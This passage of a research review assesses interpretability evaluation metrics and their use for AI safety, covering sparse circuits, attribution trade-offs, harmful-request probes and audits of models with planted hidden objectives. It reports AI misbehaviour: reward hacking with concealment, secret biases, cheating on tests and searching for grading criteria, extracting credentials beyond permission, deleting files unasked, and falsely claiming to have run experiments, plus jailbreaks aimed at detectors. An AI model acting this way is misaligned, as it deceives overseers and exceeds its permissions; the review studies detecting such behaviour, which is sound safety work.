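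The circuit a search finds also depends on the data used. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes between variation due to the sample of prompts and variation due to the researcher's choices. It measures the similarity of two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 50 in common, score 50/150, or 0.33. *CircuitKIT* repeats each search on three samples and reports this overlap alongside the faithfulness score. The overlap is useful to anyone who intends to interpret individual edges, because two equally faithful circuits can share few edges.

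Even a stable and faithful circuit only shows where a computation happens. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks don't test explanations of what the components do, and proposes one that does.

### Weight-sparse transformers

All the methods so far explain models that have already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead train models to be easier to explain and measure how much capability the models lose as a result. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

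The models learn to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation. They disabled the parts outside the circuit by setting them to their average values. They measured interpretability by the geometric mean of the number of edges across tasks, which limits the effect of one very large circuit. For example, circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary mean of 505.

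Their plot shows prediction loss on ordinary code against circuit size. For models of a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Wider models improve this tradeoff across the whole frontier. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves predictions and shrinks circuits. A sparse model had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same prediction loss.

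The factor of 16 is a ratio of edge counts. The search removes neurons and channels, and every nonzero weight between the remaining ones counts as an edge. A dense model has a nonzero weight between almost every pair it could connect, so its circuit would have more edges even with the same number of neurons. The extra edges make a circuit harder to follow, but the ratio doesn't show that a dense model uses 16 times as many separate parts.

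Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and spent about a day explaining each of three circuits. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes strings. One neuron detects quotation marks, another tells single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If that explanation is right, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model fail. The full model did fail on longer lists, and so did dense models of similar capability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count, although Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because they looked simple.

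Barez and colleagues consider larger sparse models a possible path to systems that are both capable and interpretable. Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect sparse models will probably never match the most capable models, because sparse models are so inefficient to train and run. They have also trained sparse models to mirror existing dense ones, but the results are preliminary.

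A small circuit also explains only one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that the same weight can be part of many circuits and do something different in each. It therefore examines single weights across tasks, and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually.

### Balancing the qualities of an input attribution

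Several of the qualities that people want from an input attribution's scores conflict. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, express them as losses, with lower values better:

- Faithfulness: the squared distance between the scores and the model's gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change in each part of the input.
- Stability (which they call robustness): the squared difference between the scores for different inputs, usually with more weight on similar ones.
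- Simplicity: the sum of the absolute scores.

They add a smoothness loss, which is low when neighbouring pixels have similar scores. One can fully satisfy all of these only if the gradient is the same everywhere, as in a linear model.

A model with one input x and output x² shows the conflict. Its gradient is 2 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 3.

| Scores at x = 1 and x = 3 | Faithfulness loss | Stability loss | Simplicity loss |
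|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 3.33 and 4.67 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 and 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients are perfectly faithful but unstable. Using 4 for both inputs is stable but wrong for each of them. An attribution of zero everywhere is stable and simple but explains nothing. The second row minimises the sum of the faithfulness and stability losses when they are weighted equally.

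Tadesse and colleagues' method, POE, finds such rows directly. A user chooses a weight for each loss, and the method computes the scores that minimise the weighted sum of the losses. Because these losses are convex, the frontier has no inward bends, where a weighted sum would miss points. For inputs known in advance, the calculation is a standard optimisation problem. For new inputs, POE treats gradients as noisy measurements of an unknown explanation function and estimates that function by Gaussian process regression, which can handle faithfulness, stability and smoothness.

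Older methods offer less control. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Tadesse and colleagues tested it on simple functions and found that, for x³, more noise made the scores less faithful and no more stable, although users often assume that more noise improves stability. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over noise with variance δ² gives 3x² + 3δ². This raises every score by the same amount, so the differences between inputs don't change. For an exponential function, the noise multiplies every score by the same factor above 1, which makes the scores less faithful and less stable.

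POE's better frontier is not surprising, since it minimises the same losses that the plots show. POE is useful because it lets the user choose explicitly how to balance those losses. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which faithful explanations helped people check a model against rules and stable ones helped them predict its output on changed inputs, but they did not test POE itself with users. Their main definition of faithfulness is also narrow, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole object from a picture.

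*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) tunes an existing attribution method by evolutionary search, which makes random changes to the method's settings and keeps the best. On ImageNet photos, none of the four untuned methods was best on faithfulness, sparseness and stability together, while one tuned version had better sparseness and stability than all four. However, the paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, but reports 2.24 for one method and 1.46 for the tuned version. Its printed formula for sparseness also gives higher values when the scores are more spread out. Until someone resolves these inconsistencies, the results are weak evidence that tuning balances the three measures better.

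### Testing the faithfulness measure itself

A common test of an attribution is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. However, a photo with black patches is unlike the photos the model was trained on, so accuracy may fall even if the removed pixels were unimportant. An earlier remedy, ROAR, retrains the model on photos with the pixels removed. This requires a new model for every attribution method, and the shape of the removed area can reveal what the photo showed.

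In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. They then use the same fine-tuned model to test every attribution method. Because the gaps are random, they carry no information about the class. During the test, they remove a random selection of the parts that the method ranks highly, and they never remove a larger share of the input than was missing in training.

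To check whether this works better, they needed attributions whose correct order was known. They took attributions from Grad-CAM, an established method for image models, and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each with noise. A good faithfulness measure should rank the six versions from least to most noise. The table gives the rank correlation between the amount of noise and the fall in accuracy after removing the top-ranked pixels, combined over many removal sizes. The ideal value is −1, because the top-ranked pixels in noisier attributions should include fewer important ones.

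| Measure | CIFAR-100 photos | Tiny ImageNet photos |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Partial random removal, no extra training | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR ranked the noisier attributions higher. Only F-Fidelity tended to rank the less noisy ones higher, though its order was still imperfect. When the test kept the top-ranked pixels and removed others, all four measures ranked the attributions correctly on both sets of photos. This second test was harder on sensor data from boilers, where F-Fidelity's correlation was 0.86 (the ideal is 1), compared with 0.22 for plain removal. On two text datasets, plain removal already worked almost perfectly. The benefit of F-Fidelity therefore depends on the data and on which parts the test removes.

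Zheng and colleagues also use the measure to estimate how many parts of an input an attribution should highlight. They assume that the parts fall into groups of equal influence and that the attribution ranks these groups correctly. Under these assumptions, they prove that the score rises as more parts are counted as important, until the most influential group is complete, and later falls. The turning point gives the size of that group, so a user doesn't have to choose the number of highlighted pixels in advance.

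Steps of 20% noise are large, and two attribution methods worth comparing may differ by much less. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that F-Fidelity can identify the better one. The extra training also changes the model, so a user should check that the modified model still relies on the same parts of the input as the original.

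## Do these measurements track what safety work needs?

Safety work often concerns events that are rare in ordinary text, such as a user asking for help with a weapon or a model concealing a mistake. L0, FVU and the rise in loss are averages over large samples of mostly ordinary tokens, so rare events hardly affect them.

Safety researchers use interpretability to detect harmful requests or deception, to find a model's hidden objectives before release, and to check explanations of why a model misbehaved. Each use needs its own measure of success. A study of any of these uses can test the frontier only if it compares methods or settings that differ in sparsity or fidelity.

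### What an average leaves out

Suppose a feature is present on one token in 100,000 and carries 10% of the variance on those tokens. If an SAE misses it entirely, FVU rises by about 0.1 on those tokens but by only about 0.000001 overall, for example from 0.2 to 0.200001. Prediction loss is also insensitive to rare features. If missing the feature made the correct next token seven times less likely, the loss would rise by about 2 on those tokens but by only about 0.00002 on average.

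Ordinary evaluation text may also contain too few examples of this feature. It would appear about 21 times in the 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used.

Training does little to make an SAE learn such a feature. Learning another feature that is present on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 1% of the variance there would reduce FVU ten times as much. An SAE with one spare latent would therefore reach a lower error by learning the more common feature, even if the rare one matters more for safety.

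Average readability can mislead too. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an imaginary SAE in which most latents each respond to one pair of words, while a few unreadable latents do all the reconstruction. This SAE looks very readable if the average counts every latent equally. The researchers recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it is active. The weighted average describes the latents a reader usually encounters, but neither average suits a search for rare signs of danger. The weighted one gives a latent active on one token in 100,000 a thousandth of the weight of one active on one token in 100.

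Smith and colleagues also tried penalising frequently active latents in JumpReLU SAEs. This largely removed latents active on more than about 10% of tokens, and many of those latents had seemed uninterpretable. Readability, weighted by how often each latent is active, stayed about the same or improved. But error at a given L0 was slightly higher, so someone judging only by the frontier would have rejected the change.

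### Detecting harmful requests and deception

A detector has to catch most harmful requests without raising many false alarms. With a million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms. The usual score, AUC, averages over all false-alarm rates, so detectors with similar AUCs can perform very differently at the low rates that matter.

Suppose one detector ranks 98% of harmful requests above every harmless one and the remaining 2% below every harmless one. A second detector ranks every harmful request above 98% of harmless ones but below the other 2%. Both have an AUC of 0.98. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first catches 98% of harmful requests and the second catches none.

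The detector must also work on unfamiliar requests, because people who want to get past it will change their wording. Smith and colleagues designed their main experiment to test this. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to stop a model from refusing. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. It also contained harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to list synonyms for words in a dangerous instruction.

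They expected SAEs to do well here, for the same reason as Kantamneni and colleagues, but an ordinary linear probe on the activations did better, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using one SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents handled new prompts of the familiar kind but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

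To see whether the SAEs were losing relevant information, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructions. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes on the original activations.

| Test data | Original SAEs | SAEs trained further on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 0.048 | 0.039 |

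For the original SAEs, the loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on new prompts of a familiar kind. The SAEs with further training did slightly worse on familiar prompts and better on unfamiliar ones. These differences are small enough to be noise, but a developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed the larger loss on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs at several sparsity levels (L0 values). The further training helped most at low L0, but the SAE probes did not match the linear probe overall, so moving along the frontier did not solve the problem. The experiment gives less evidence about whether a better frontier would help, because it did not compare SAE types with better and worse curves on this task.

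The procedure favoured the linear probe in one way. Before training any probes, Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to find and remove accidental differences between their datasets, such as that only the harmless prompts included questions. Otherwise, the linear probe might have relied on question marks and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers think they could have found these differences in other ways, but finding them is still a practical benefit of SAEs that the final scores don't measure.

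The scores also don't show that the linear probe is ready for use. Even if all 3,850 unfamiliar prompts had been harmless and none had caused a false alarm, the actual false-alarm rate could have been as high as 0.08%, or 800 per million requests. Linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deception, according to results Smith and colleagues cite from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

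Developers have used latents as detectors anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search for signs of deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating in transcripts from training. For each chosen latent, Anthropic took the highest activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Using the maximum avoids diluting a brief signal, but checking more latents flags more ordinary transcripts. With 50 independent latents, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag.

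Anthropic had Claude group the flagged transcripts and discard uninteresting groups, then people reviewed the most concerning ones. In one transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files containing the grading criteria. Examples like this show that the search can find real misbehaviour, but they don't show how much it misses. Anthropic used one SAE on one layer, so the results can't show whether a more accurate or sparser SAE would have found more.

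### Finding a hidden objective before release

In an audit, an investigator looks for unwanted behaviour without knowing what it is. The most direct test of a tool is to plant a behaviour in a model and compare how often investigators find it with and without the tool, given the same time. The test should also count false positives and include models trained in different ways.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues held such an exercise with human teams. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the target as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The objective was to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train the model, and the model had also learned to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are far too few to measure what any one tool added, and searching text by meaning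 was a good alternative to SAEs. The exercise tested whether audits can succeed and did not compare SAEs at different points on a frontier.

Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The models were given 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and made-up citations. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

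The investigator could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each audit it submitted ten guesses, and an AI judge counted the audit as successful if any guess was right. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool. The table shows some of the results.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
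| Text completion, with many automatically written openings | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's messages, with automatically written prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's answer for it, with automatically written openings | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of target. The five tools that use activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training. An evaluation on only the easier models would have overstated the benefit of these five tools.

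Sheshadri and colleagues used a single public SAE, so these results don't test the frontier. The investigator saw labels for the 50 most active latents at each token, except tokens whose labels had no common theme. A better SAE might have helped, but some failures had another cause. In a model that cheated on programming tests, some of the SAE's active latents represented the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator saw them but still asked only generic questions about puzzles and code.

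To illustrate the benefits, Sheshadri and colleagues chose an example in which the model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. Latents for regulation and criticism of government raised success from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but two of the prompting tools reached 15 in 16 on the same model. The scoring also does not penalise the nine or ten wrong guesses an investigator may make. This matters because models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and in a real audit someone would have to investigate each one.

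#### Explanations in ordinary language

Another approach replaces the SAE's dictionary with text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. They train both models to reduce the reconstruction error. The trained systems have an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4. They have no L0, so their simplicity depends on how long and readable the text is.

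AI investigators given these descriptions found the cause of misbehaviour in the model from Marks and colleagues more often than investigators with other tools, and could do so even without the training data that had produced the objective. This is good evidence for the method on that model, but it doesn't show that accurate reconstruction produced the benefit, since the descriptions are also much easier to read than a list of latents.

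Bazzani and Mossing (2026) come closer to testing fidelity in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and scored them repeatedly over 500 training steps, averaging over four versions with three seeds each. Some tests used knowledge the model could not reliably state, such as the date someone wrote a passage of prose. Qwen3-8B answered better from the autoencoders' descriptions than from the original text under almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

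All the scores they tracked improved sharply over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving but the scores diverged:

- Investigators' chances of recovering a secret word from a model trained to hide it, or a concept that researchers had injected, kept rising for most of training.
- Scores for identifying a blog author's age or telling whether a misleading hint had caused an error stayed flat.
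- Scores for dating a passage or naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer fell.

Better fidelity predicted better auditing early in training, but later it was a poor guide to which checkpoint to use. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces information an auditor wants with information more useful for reconstruction. Quoting the original text is one way to reconstruct well without explaining anything. In one version, descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. A network given just the last 12 tokens, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full system. The version that quoted the text did not do clearly worse on most of the auditing tests, so quoting alone does not account for the declines.

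The experiment has no sparsity axis and covers only one fairly small language model, so it can't replace a comparison of SAE frontiers. It does avoid a problem with the other audits, which changed the whole tool at once and so couldn't separate the effect of fidelity from that of readability or ease of use.

The same study shows that the best number of tokens to average over depends on what an auditor wants to find. Describing every token of a long transcript takes a lot of compute, so Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average activation over several tokens. The secret word appeared mostly at the start of the model's answer, and averaging over more tokens made it steadily harder to find. Signs that the model was making up a result were spread over the whole invented passage, and averaging helped to find them until the averaged span grew longer than the passage.

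### Checking why a model misbehaved

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer after seeing a misleading hint. A description of its activations might mention the hint, but the model could have made the same mistake without it. To test whether the hint caused the mistake, one has to remove the hint and see if the answer changes. A useful method should also predict the result of this test better than someone who has read only the transcript.

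Bazzani and Mossing built such a test from multiple-choice questions. They ran each question five times with the hint and five times without it, kept the questions with consistent answers, and asked a judge to tell from the descriptions whether the hint had caused the error. These judgements did not improve as fidelity increased. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others in which several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, predicted the effect of edits to a prompt no better than the transcript alone. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, reconstructing them more accurately would not help.

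Intervening on activations is another causal test. In one session in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a coding task and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active during the attempt. If the latent simply promoted this behaviour, amplifying it should have made such attempts more common.

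Both amplifying and suppressing the latent made the search less common. When it was suppressed, the model looked for ordinary ways to finish the task, whereas amplifying it made the model more often refuse and call the task unsafe. In some other cases, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic concludes that such latents represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is wrong. Testing only one strength could therefore have led to the opposite conclusion about a latent's effect, regardless of the SAE's fidelity.

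Anthropic ran a wider test on destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. It replayed real sessions from just before the action and steered the model with many candidate directions. The three groups with reliable effects were positive emotions, negative emotions and careful character traits. Anthropic found these directions by contrasting activations on different texts, without using the SAE. Directions for calm and relaxation made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less.

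An explanation is also more credible if it leads to a cause that someone can confirm independently. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions suggesting that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The descriptions led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages. Finding those examples supports the explanation far better than a low reconstruction error would.

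Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a case that is harder to judge. An early version of the model wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that one had won in its test runs, but the model had no tool for running code. Descriptions of its activations included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript alone shows that the report was false. If the descriptions are accurate, the model also represented the report as false, but a reader can't confirm that from the transcript.

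A good reconstruction does not settle such claims either, because *Natural Language Autoencoders* and similar methods can use an untrue phrase to rebuild an activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests this by reversing a claim in a description and measuring how much the reconstruction changes. It reports a case where the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a related objection to relying on reconstruction when developers use the text to explain a model's actions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions can contain false details, and look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

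Anthropic did not vary the sparsity or fidelity of its tools in any of these investigations, so they can't show whether a better frontier would have produced better explanations. The investigations are evidence about what the tools can find and about the value of causal tests.

### Should tasks replace general measures?

After their negative results, Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority and argued that the field should put much less effort into improving sparsity–fidelity curves. They would rather researchers study why SAEs fail on tasks and test whether a change fixes those failures. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which accompanied the study of 113 datasets by Kantamneni and colleagues, similarly warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

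Google DeepMind's interpretability team extended this into a general programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). It says researchers should start from problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, choose those where their skills give them an advantage, and measure progress on proxy tasks. The case for this approach is strongest when a simple alternative exists. If a linear probe detects harmful requests almost perfectly, a developer has no reason to prefer an SAE with a lower FVU.

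One objection is that nobody knows which tasks will matter in future. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Another objection, also raised about probing and steering, is that the tasks start from known concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, and that most of the negative results therefore come from the wrong kind of task.

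Task scores can also become targets. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic programme but warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely the task is to drift from its purpose. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that pursuing a task metric will crowd out efforts to understand models.

*AuditBench* gives some support to the worry about narrow tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools using quick tests of whether the output contained useful evidence, but some tools that did well on such tests did not help the investigator. A tool's usefulness also depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour. A developer who optimised for one quick test or one type of target could therefore build a tool that fails in a real audit.

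These objections are good reasons to use many tasks, including open-ended searches, and to keep studying models without an immediate application. They are a much weaker defence of the sparsity–fidelity curve. Newton's example supports pursuing understanding, but a better score doesn't guarantee better understanding. An SAE can improve its curve by learning mixtures of features, and a text-based autoencoder can improve its reconstructions while its descriptions become less useful. Someone who wants a general measure for safety work could instead report fidelity on deliberately collected rare cases and unfamiliar data, alongside the usual average.

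To test the frontier directly, researchers could give the same investigator several SAEs that differ only in type or L0, with the same layer, training data and labelling procedure. Comparing two types at three L0 values on the 56 models in *AuditBench* would take 5,376 audits. With that many audits, two equally useful SAEs would rarely differ by more than about 4.5 points by chance. The experiment could therefore detect an advantage much smaller than the 22.5 points that the best prompting tool gained over plain chat.
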